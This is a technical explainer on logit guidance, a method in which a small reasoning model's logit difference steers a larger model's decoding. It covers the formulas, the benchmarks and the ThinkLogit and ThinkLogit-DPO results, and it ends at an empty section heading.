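# Steering a large language model's reasoning with the logits of a small reasoning model

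## Background: next-token scores, reasoning models and the benchmarks used

Logit guidance steers a large language model with a much smaller one. Researchers first train the small model to reason at length. Then, at every step as the large model writes an answer, they measure how that training changed the small model's scores for the possible next words, and they add the same change to the large model's scores. The large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) apply the method to mathematics, science and programming problems. The system in the second paper is called ThinkLogit.

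### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

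p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after a line of algebra the only plausible next tokens are "So", "Then" and "Wait", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The model then adds one token to the text and runs again on the longer text, repeating this until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, here "So". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Wait" comes up about one time in eleven.

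Temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit before softmax. Values below 1 widen the gaps between logits, values above 1 narrow them, and values close to 0 amount to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.6, which Zhang and colleagues use in their main experiments, the three probabilities become 82%, 15% and 3%. Many experiments also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and drops the rest. With p at 0.95 and the temperature at 0.6, "Wait" would be dropped.

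Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Adding d to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by e^d. For example, raising the logit of "Wait" from 0 to 2 increases its probability at temperature 1 from 9% to 42%. Because each chosen token becomes part of the model's input, one different token can change the rest of the answer.

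### What a reasoning model does differently

A language model cannot delete a token once it has generated it, so it can correct an early mistake only by writing more. Ordinary models seldom do this. They set out a solution in a few steps, and if an early step is wrong, the final answer usually is too.

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers: extended working that tries alternatives, backtracks and checks itself. Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. An invented trace might run like this:

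> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so 25 + 16 = 41. Wait, 12 is in both lists, so I have counted it twice. I should subtract the multiples of 4 × 6 = 24. There are 4 of those, which leaves 37. But 12 is not a multiple of 24, so that can't be right. The numbers in both lists are the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them, so 41 − 8 = 33. Let me check on a smaller range. Up to 12 the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 12, which makes four, and the same method gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. That matches, so the answer is 33.

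An ordinary model could easily have stopped at 41. The trace gets past two wrong answers, and each change of direction depends on a single word, first "Wait" and then "But".

Real traces are far longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, gives results on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an ordinary model from OpenAI, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. These two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so a fairer comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that DeepSeek built from the same starting point as R1. On the 2024 AIME, a school contest, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%.

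Generating more tokens is not enough by itself to make a model reason well. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Because the attempts were separate, none could build on another the way a later step in a long chain of thought can correct an earlier one.

Zhang and colleagues count words such as "alternatively" and "suppose" as signs of branching out, "mistake" and "wrong" as signs of backtracking, and "verify" and "substitute" as signs of checking. This is a rough way to tell real backtracking from padding, because the backtracking list also includes "but" and "again", which appear in any prose, and a model can write "let me verify" without verifying anything. The counts show that a style is present, but accuracy figures are needed to judge whether it helps.

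### Two ways to make a reasoning model

Both start from an existing language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its weights change.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and gave one reward for correctness and another for keeping to the required format. Each answer's value in training was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the format reward is left aside, each correct answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Updates then make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16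 are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero how to backtrack, but during training its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning traces. The traces were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1.

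The other route is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one's traces. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer. It then fine-tuned several openly available models to reproduce these texts token by token, without reinforcement learning. The resulting R1-Distill models range from 1.5 billion weights (1.5B) to 70B.

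For models of modest size, distillation seems to be a better choice than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried both on the same 32B model, which scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after distillation and 47.0% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reward behavior the model already produces occasionally, while distillation can introduce behavior from another model. Zhang and colleagues take their main small model from the distilled family, and Ouyang and colleagues use small models trained by reinforcement learning, so the two studies transfer slightly different things.

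Both routes take more compute and memory on a large model, because each training step has to run forwards and backwards through all the weights and store the intermediate results. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to write a great many long answers and, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, usually keeps several copies of the model loaded at once.

### The target, the guider and the small base

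Hence the appeal of training only a small model. Logit guidance involves three models, and their names recur throughout.

The target is the large model, which gets no further training. The guider is a small model that has been trained for reasoning, and the small base is the same model before that training. Some papers call the guider the expert and the small base the amateur or anti-expert. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the target is Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model from Alibaba. The guider is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, about a twentieth of the target's size, and the small base is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from which DeepSeek made the guider.

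A guider's logits reflect both a 1.5B model's ability on the problem, which is often poor, and what training for reasoning added. Subtracting the small base's logits is meant to leave only the effect of that training, and the method adds this difference to the target's logits.

The question is whether training the small model can also improve the large one without changing the large one's weights. To show that it can, the guided target should beat both the target alone and the guider alone, because anyone who can run the guided target could run just the guider with far less compute. Comparing the guided target with a fine-tuned target then shows how much of the benefit of fine-tuning the guidance captures.

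### The benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence on text problems comes from a handful of public tests with answers that a program can check.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour contest of 15 questions for strong school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The MAA sets two versions a year, which makes 30 problems.
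- AMC refers to the easier American Mathematics Competitions, whose top scorers go on to the AIME; the usual test set has 40 problems from 2023.
- MATH-500 is a random selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition questions with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report their main results on level 5 only.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it, the set keeps questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. Blind guessing scores 25%.
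- LiveCodeBench is a growing set of programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, gave each problem its release date, so that testers can pick problems newer than a model's training data, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests.

The contest sets are so small that one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. A gain of two or three points on a single year's AIME is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

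Scores also depend on how much a model is allowed to write. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scores 28.9% on the 2024 AIME in DeepSeek's report, where the limit was 32,768 tokens, and 16.2% in that of Zhang and colleagues, where it was 8,192. The lower limit probably explains most of the gap, since a trace that hits it before reaching an answer scores nothing, but no one has run the two set-ups side by side. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and the test are the same.

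### avg@k and pass@k

Because sampling is random, a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Greedy decoding would remove the randomness, but DeepSeek found that it leads to more repetition and erratic scores in reasoning models. So testers sample k answers to each problem and summarise them in one of two ways.

Avg@k is the mean accuracy over all the answers, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For example, suppose two models each answer two problems four times. Model A gets three of four right on the first problem and one of four on the second. Model B gets all four right on the first and none on the second. Both have an avg@4 of 50%, but A's pass@4 is 100% because it solved each problem at least once, while B's is 50%.

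Checking whether any of exactly k answers is right gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead sample a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For A's second problem, with n = 4 and c = 1, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The final score is the average over problems. Several papers, including DeepSeek's, write "pass@1" for an average over many samples, which is the same quantity as avg@k.

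As Chen and colleagues note, pass@k is the score a model would get if someone who already knew how to test its k answers picked the best one. A high pass@k is therefore more useful to a programmer with a good test suite than to a student with 16 different answers to a contest problem and no way to check them. The measure is almost meaningless on multiple-choice questions, since random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. It also favours variety, so any method that makes a model's answers more varied can raise pass@k without making a typical answer better. For one model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

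## How the logit difference is computed and added

At every token, logit guidance computes

guided logits = target logits + α × (guider logits − small base logits)

and applies softmax to the result. The part in brackets is the logit difference. It holds one number for each token in the vocabulary, positive where training raised the small model's score for that token and negative where it lowered it. The guidance strength α sets how much of the difference to add. At α = 0 the target writes alone; Zhang and colleagues use α = 1 by default. The sum only makes sense if the same position in all three lists of logits stands for the same token, so the three models need a common vocabulary, or a mapping from one vocabulary to the other.

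### One decoding step

Suppose the text so far is a question and a few lines of working. All three models take this text as input and output their logits. The numbers below are invented and cover only three candidate tokens.

| | "So" | "Wait" | "Thus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Small base | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Guider | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Logit difference | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Guided target, α = 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
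| Guided target, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The target alone gives "Wait" a probability of 9%. Guidance at α = 1 raises this to 84% and lowers "So" from 67% to 11%. At α = 0.5, both tokens have a probability of 42%.

The program then samples a token from the guided probabilities and appends it to a single text that all three models share. If the token is "Wait", all three models run again on the text ending in "Wait", including the small base model, which would rarely have produced that token there. The next logit difference therefore measures how training changed the way the small model continues after "Wait". The target model also has to continue from there, using whatever relevant knowledge it has.

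The same calculation can be written with probabilities:

guided probability ∝ target probability × (guider probability / small base probability)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, training raised the small model's probability of "Wait" from 7.8% to 82%, a factor of 10.6, and cut the probabilities of the other two tokens to about a fifth of their previous values. Guidance at α = 1 multiplies the target's probabilities by these factors and rescales the results.

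### What the subtraction removes

If the guider and the small base model have the same logits, the difference is zero and the target's probabilities do not change for any value of α. The probabilities also stay the same if the guider's logits are all higher by the same amount, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output.

Adding the logit difference cancels mistakes that both small models share, which is its main advantage over averaging the target's logits with the guider's. Suppose the text so far ends in "17 × 24 = 4" and the next digit should be 0. The target gives "0" a logit of 4 and "1" a logit of 1, so it writes the correct digit 95% of the time. Both small models give "0" a logit of 1 and "1" a logit of 3. The difference between them is zero for both digits, so the target stays at 95% under guidance. Averaging the target's logits with the guider's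 gives 2.5 and 2, which lowers the correct digit to 62%. In the earlier example, averaging would have raised "Wait" to 40%, so it does pass on some of the reasoning habit, but also the small model's poor arithmetic.

Subtraction does not remove mistakes that the guider's training introduced or strengthened. If the guider's logit for the wrong digit were 5 instead of 3, the difference would add 2 to the target's logit for that digit, and the target's chance of choosing the correct digit would drop from 95% to 73%.

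### Where the formula came from

This form of the formula, including α, comes from research on toxic text. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 1.4 million inoffensive web comments and another on about 160,000 toxic ones. It subtracted the second copy's logits from the first's and added the difference to the logits of GPT-2 Large, with α = 2. When each model continued each harmless prompt 25 times, GPT-2 Large alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts, and the guided model for 13%. The copy trained on inoffensive comments still did so for 46% when used alone, so most of the reduction came from the contrast between the two copies. A pair built from the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity just as effectively, though the text was somewhat less fluent. The subtracted model in *DExperts* was trained to produce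 toxic text, whereas in logit guidance for reasoning it is the small base, which is the guider before training.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman et al., 2022) uses two models that differ only in size. It subtracts the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's and searches for text where these differences have a high total. Log-probabilities work as well as logits here because the two differ only by a constant. Small models produce repetitive and off-topic text more often than large ones, and the subtraction reduces both problems. Human raters preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods, places this method and DExperts in the same family.

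Contrastive decoding also showed that such differences can be enormous for tokens that are unlikely under every model. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring token was the nonsensical "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of about three in a billion and the small model less than one in ten trillion, a ratio of nearly 40,000. Logit guidance is less vulnerable to this problem because the target's own low score stays in the sum, but a reasoning trace has thousands of tokens, and the problem could occur at any of them.

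Li and colleagues dropped every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. DExperts applied the top-p cut-off to the target before adding the difference. Applying the cut-off first could harm reasoning. In the example above, "So" and "Thus" have 91% of the target's probability, so a cut-off at 0.9 would remove "Wait" before the difference could raise its probability. Applying the same cut-off after the addition would keep "Wait".

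*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) takes the difference between a small model's logits before and after fine-tuning and adds it to a larger model's logits, without scaling it by α. The paper calls this emulated fine-tuning. In one example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small chat model favored places as answers but did not identify the right one. A large model without chat training put weight on the right city but also on his year of birth. Combining the two gave the right city.

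They also ran the method in the other direction, adding a large model's fine-tuning to a small base, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large base mostly improved factual accuracy, closing nearly 70% of the gap between the small and large chat models. Adding a large model's fine-tuning to a small base mostly improved helpfulness. This suggests that logit guidance is limited, because fine-tuning a large model seems to teach it something that fine-tuning a small one does not.

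Mitchell and colleagues found that the combined model's probabilities were close to the small chat model's for most tokens, with large shifts at a few. To save time, they therefore had the small chat model draft several tokens at once and the other models check the draft in a single pass. This made generation almost 2.5 times faster with identical output.

### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same formula on standard benchmarks and called it proxy-tuning. They used Meta's Llama 2 models, which come in matching base and chat versions. The 7B chat model was the guider, the 7B base model was the small base, and the 13B and 70B base models were the targets. They also tested the 13B and 70B chat models to compare proxy-tuning with fine-tuning the targets directly. The table gives their results for the 70B target, in percent.

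| Test | Target alone | Guider alone | Guided target | Fine-tuned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions, win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions, multiple choice) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA (written answers) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| ToxiGen (toxic output, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

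Liu and colleagues report an average recovery rate of 88%, which is the share of the gap between the untrained target and its fine-tuned version that guidance closed. This average overstates how much guidance helps. On GSM, the test that most resembles reasoning, the rate is 53%. The untrained target is also a very low starting point, because a base model often fails to address the question, and the guider alone closes much of the gap by answering it. Measured from the guider's score instead, guidance closed 31% of the remaining gap on GSM and 70% on AlpacaFarm.

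The method did better when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on GSM's training problems. That 7B model scored 40.6% alone, the 70B model it guided scored 53.9%, and a 70B model fine-tuned on the same problems scored 67.9%.

On programming, however, guidance usually made things worse than running the guider alone. The guider was a 7B model that Meta had trained further on code, and it solved 68.9% of one set of Python problems and 53.6% of another, with ten attempts each. Guiding the 13B target gave 65.7% and 42.8%, and guiding the 70B target gave 70.7% and 50.6%. Liu and colleagues explain this by regrouping the formula at α = 1:

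guided logits = guider + (target − small base)

The method can be seen as adding to the guider what a larger size contributes to a general model. That contribution may be of little use to a guider with a lot of specialised training, or may interfere with how it works. This could happen with reasoning guiders, since they have also had specialised training.

Liu and colleagues also found that guidance had more effect where the 13B target set up a calculation than where it stated the result. In the target's solutions to GSM problems, guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations and 0.056 on the right-hand side. This is consistent with the hope that a guider can supply the method while the target supplies the facts. On TruthfulQA, answers became steadily more truthful as the guidance strength α rose from 0.2 to 2, but they were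 most informative at 0.4, probably because stronger guidance made the model decline to answer more often.

A guider can help even when it is much weaker than the target. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on news articles and used it to steer OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent events. Training raised the small model's own score from 28.4% to only 37.2%, but steering with it raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2% to 56.5%.

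### The logit difference as a reward

Mitchell and colleagues used reinforcement learning theory to offer a reason why a change in a small model's logits should suit a large model. Zhang and colleagues repeat this justification.

Let x be a question, y a complete answer and r(x, y) the reward for that answer. Write S₀ for the small base and S for the guider. A common form of reinforcement learning looks for the model P with the highest average value of

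r(x, y) − β log [P(y|x) / S₀(y|x)]

over the answers that P itself writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from S₀. Subtracting it penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model is

S(y|x) = S₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x sum to 1. To check this, substitute the formula back into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between P and S. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at P = S.

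Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [S(y|x) / S₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose a small base model gives a right answer and a wrong one 50% each, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The trained model gives them 88% and 12%. The logarithms of the ratios of trained to base probability are 0.57 and −1.43. Their difference, 2, times β is 1, which is the difference in reward. Anyone who has the model from before and after training can therefore recover the reward up to a constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) builds a widely used training method on this identity.

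Now write L for the target and multiply its probability for each answer by the guider's ratio:

L(y|x) × [S(y|x) / S₀(y|x)]^α ∝ L(y|x) × exp(α r(x, y)/β)

This has the same form as the formula for the best model, with L in place of S₀ and a penalty of β/α. In theory, the guided target is the model that reinforcement learning would have produced from the target, given the small model's reward. Doubling α corresponds to training with half the penalty. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this relationship to try out different penalties without retraining, by mixing a single model's logits from before and after training.

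### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivation rescales the probabilities of whole answers once, over all possible answers. Logit guidance rescales at every token, so the two can give different results.

Suppose an answer can begin with A, a risky approach that leads to either a right or a wrong result, or with B, a safe approach that leads to a single middling result. With β = 1, the rewards can be set so that training multiplies the small model's probability of a right result by 1.8 and of a wrong result by 0.2, and leaves its probability of B unchanged.

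| Answer | Small base | Guider | Target | Target rescaled over whole answers | Target rescaled at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then right | 25% | 45% | 40% | 58% | 49% |
| A, then wrong | 25% | 5% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The small base model goes wrong half the time after starting with A, so A is no better for it on average than B, and training leaves its choice of first token at 50–50. The logit difference for that token is therefore zero, and the guided target also begins with A half the time. But the target is right four times out of five after A, and if it had gone through reinforcement learning itself, it would have learned to choose A 60% of the time. Multiplying the target's 80% and 20% after A by the guider's ratios gives 1.44 and 0.04, a total of 1.48, compared with a total of 1 after B. The total is higher after A because A is the better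 start for this target, but rescaling the probabilities at each token removes that difference.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the token-by-token version as an approximation, needed because summing over all possible answers is infeasible. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues derive a result for whole answers from token logits without discussing how the two differ.

The same problem arises in power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to lowering the temperature only if the product of the rescaling totals along an answer is the same for every answer. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), power sampling favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with several less probable ones. *Power-SMC*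 (2026) corrects for this difference by giving each partial answer a weight that carries the lost totals forward. A similar correction should be possible for logit guidance, but it would require writing several answers in parallel.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what a single token's ratio measures when training has reached its optimum:

β log (guider probability / small base probability) = reward for the token + value after it − value before it

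Value here means the expected future reward, which depends on how the small base model tends to continue. A token's logit difference therefore reflects whether that token is a good choice for a small model. A 32B model may not need a check that a 1.5B model needs, and it may be right to take a step that is too risky for the smaller model.

### What the guider learned

Zhang and colleagues distilled their main guider from DeepSeek-R1, so it never went through the training that the derivation assumes, with its reward and its penalty for moving away from the small base model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, namely the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities and the base model's. But this makes the argument nearly circular, because the "reward" then measures only how much more probable training made an answer. Imitation makes R1's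 turns of phrase more probable along with its habit of checking, so only experiments can show whether following this reward leads to more correct answers. Guiders trained by reinforcement learning, like those of Ouyang and colleagues, fit the theory better, although a real training run stops short of the optimum.

Some evidence also suggests that ratios of this kind are a poor measure of individual steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small models trained so that the ratio for a whole solution reflects whether its final answer is correct. Such training fixes only the total, and many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit equally well. Two models of this type scored 27.8 and 25.4 out of 100 on a test of finding the mistake in a worked solution. Training the ratio at every point in the solution raised the score to 39.1. The problem may be milder for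 a guider, because it has to generate text from its token probabilities and, if distilled, learned from every token of the traces.

Researchers cannot work out β from the two small models either. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a large model on the same log-ratio. They point out that the size of the log-ratio depends on a penalty set during the small model's training, and that this penalty cannot be worked out afterwards. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect α = 1 to be right for a particular target, and researchers have to find a good value by trial and error.

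### Reading another model's text

The guider learned to continue traces like its own, but during guidance its input is text that the target has largely shaped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch can limit the method, and later train the guider on the target's answers to reduce it. Gao and colleagues cite earlier findings that rewards based on such ratios generalize less well to unfamiliar text than rewards from purpose-built reward models, and may depend heavily on superficial features of wording.

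Length could make this better or worse. In the DExperts experiments, the guided model wrote at most 20 tokens per prompt, whereas a reasoning trace can run to thousands, and a bad adjustment early on affects everything after it. But once the text contains a few instances of "Wait" followed by a correction, it looks more like the guider's training data. The target may then continue in the same style with less help, since language models tend to continue patterns in their input. The small base model would do so too, which would shrink the logit difference and let the target's own logits determine more of the later tokens.

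## ThinkLogit: a 1.5B reasoning model guides a 32B model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a 1.5B model's logit difference can make a 32B model reason at length and solve more problems. The target model is the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The guider is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a guidance strength α of 1. Each system answers every question eight times at temperature 0.6, with at most 8,192 tokens per answer, and the score is avg@8.

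### Results on six benchmarks

The tests consist of 30 problems from each AIME, 40 from the AMC, 134 from level 5 of MATH-500, 198 from GPQA Diamond and 200 from LiveCodeBench. The table gives accuracy in percent. ThinkLogit-DPO is a variant with a retrained guider.

| Test | Guider alone | Target alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
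| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| MATH level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 |

Plain ThinkLogit raises the target's average score by 7.5 points, a relative gain of 21.5%. But the guider alone beats the target on three of the six tests. The average gain is 5.0 points over the better of the two models on each test.

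On AIME 2025 almost nothing remains. The guided target scores 19.2% and the guider alone 18.8%, a difference of one answer in 240.

GPQA Diamond is better evidence for the method. The guider scores 28.9% there, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, yet its guidance raises the target's score from 36.9% to 41.8%. The guider is therefore very unlikely to have supplied the scientific knowledge behind the gain. The same reasoning applies to programming, where the guider scores 12 points below the target and guidance adds almost 6 points.

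However, some of these gains may have little to do with long reasoning. A base model often answers badly because it has not learned to answer questions, as Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning results showed. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the 32B model, which is not a reasoning model either. It scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond, above the guided base model on both. They used greedy decoding, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ThinkLogit started from a low baseline. Zhang and colleagues also compare ThinkLogit with two 32B models fine-tuned by other teams, which score much higher, averaging 52% and 60%.

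In one printed example, the two models do solve a problem together that neither solves alone. The problem gives some remainders of a cubic polynomial P and asks for P(5). On its own, the guider answers 100 and the target answers 55. The guided target starts to write a Python program, abandons it for algebra, rechecks a substitution that produced a strange fraction, and gets the correct answer, 15.

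### When guidance starts and how strong it is

In both preprints, the target model generates the first 100 tokens alone before guidance begins. The conference version reports the same scores but leaves out this warm-up, so implementing its formula as printed could give worse results. Zhang and colleagues give the figures in the first preprint, where they varied the settings one at a time.

| Setting | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Tokens per AMC answer |
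|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 8.3 | 57.2 | 835 |
| α = 1, 100-token warm-up | 19.2 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| α = 1, no warm-up | 17.9 | 50.9 | 6,442 |
| α = 0.5, 100-token warm-up | 5.8 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| α = 1.5, 100-token warm-up | 13.3 | 41.9 | 3,381 |

Without the warm-up, the guided target repeats itself more and does worse on the AMC than it does unguided. In the second preprint, Zhang and colleagues found that warm-ups of 50 to 200 tokens worked and that longer ones brought back the target's usual short answers, probably because the target needs only about 835 tokens for a whole AMC solution, so a warm-up of 500 or 1,000 tokens often leaves little to guide.

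Surprisingly, setting α to half strength gives a score of 36.6%, well below the scores with no guidance (57.2%) and full guidance (62.2%). Zhang and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps half the logit difference is enough to make the target model interrupt its solution, but too little to help it make use of the interruption.

A later sweep that added 0.75 and 1.25 also found α = 1 to be best. Zhang and colleagues call the setting robust because they used it for all six benchmarks and every pair of models without adjustment. That is convenient, but the method is still sensitive to α, since it loses 20 points or more when α changes by 0.5. Someone with a new target would have to check that 1 is still the right value.

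### ThinkLogit-DPO: retraining the guider for its target

ThinkLogit-DPO retrains the guider on answers from both models to reduce the mismatch between the guider's training data and the text it processes during guidance. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

1. The target and the guider each answer about 5,800 questions five times. The questions come from levels 4 and 5 of the MATH training set. A program checks the final answers and finds 43% of the target's and 65% of the guider's correct.
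2. The program pairs a correct answer from one model with a wrong answer from the other to the same question. In 11,974 pairs the target's short answer is right and the guider's long one is wrong. In 43,209 pairs it is the other way round.
3. Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 of these pairs at random. About 78% of them should therefore favor the guider's answer.
4. DPO trains the guider to make the correct answer in each pair more probable relative to the wrong one.
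5. The retrained guider takes the old guider's place in the formula. The small base model stays the same.

In step 4, the reward r for an answer is again β times the logarithm of a probability ratio, here the new guider's probability divided by the old guider's. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r(correct) − r(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). At the start the new guider is identical to the old one, so both rewards are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 5 and lowers that of the wrong one by 5, the rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. As the gap between the rewards widens, the pair has less influence on the weights. A change of 5 is small for an answer of several thousand tokens, only about a thousandth per token.

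The retraining takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues froze the guider's existing weights and trained 78 million extra ones, which took about four hours on 48 GB graphics cards.

Pairs in which the target is right should keep the guider from spoiling solutions the target would get right alone, and pairs in which the guider is right should strengthen its guidance where the target tends to fail. Mixing the two probably also makes the guider rely less on style and more on correctness. Within either group alone, the better answer always comes from the same model, so the guider could lower its loss just by learning to favor short answers or long ones.

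Zhang and colleagues compared the mixture with other ways of retraining the guider, and scored each guided target on the AMC.

| Extra training for the guider | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|
| None (plain ThinkLogit) | 62.2 |
| DPO on both groups of pairs | 63.7 |
| DPO on the guider's own correct and wrong answers | 58.8 |
| DPO only on pairs where the guider is right | 57.2 |
| DPO only on pairs where the target is right | 51.9 |
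| Imitating correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9 |
| Imitating the guider's own correct answers | 55.6 |
| Imitating the target's correct answers | 44.7 |

Training the guider to imitate the target hurts most, presumably because the guider learns to write short solutions and loses the long reasoning it is supposed to pass on. In the first preprint, AMC answers averaged 2,872 tokens with a guider trained this way, compared with 4,343 under plain ThinkLogit.

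Judging by the table, retraining the guider usually lowers the score. Six of the seven recipes score below no retraining, and the seventh beats it by 1.5 points, or five answers out of 320. Zhang and colleagues draw the less cautious conclusion that both groups of pairs are necessary, but on AIME 2025 the guider's own answers made almost equally good training pairs, scoring 21.2% against 21.7% for the mixture.

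ThinkLogit-DPO averages about one point more than plain ThinkLogit over the six benchmarks. Its largest gain is 3.2 points on MATH level 5, the test closest to its training questions. On LiveCodeBench it scores 1.7 points lower than plain ThinkLogit, though still higher than the target model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the training pairs, which were all mathematical. They give no score for the retrained guider alone, so part of the gain in mathematics could come from the guider itself becoming better at mathematics.

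### Other guiders

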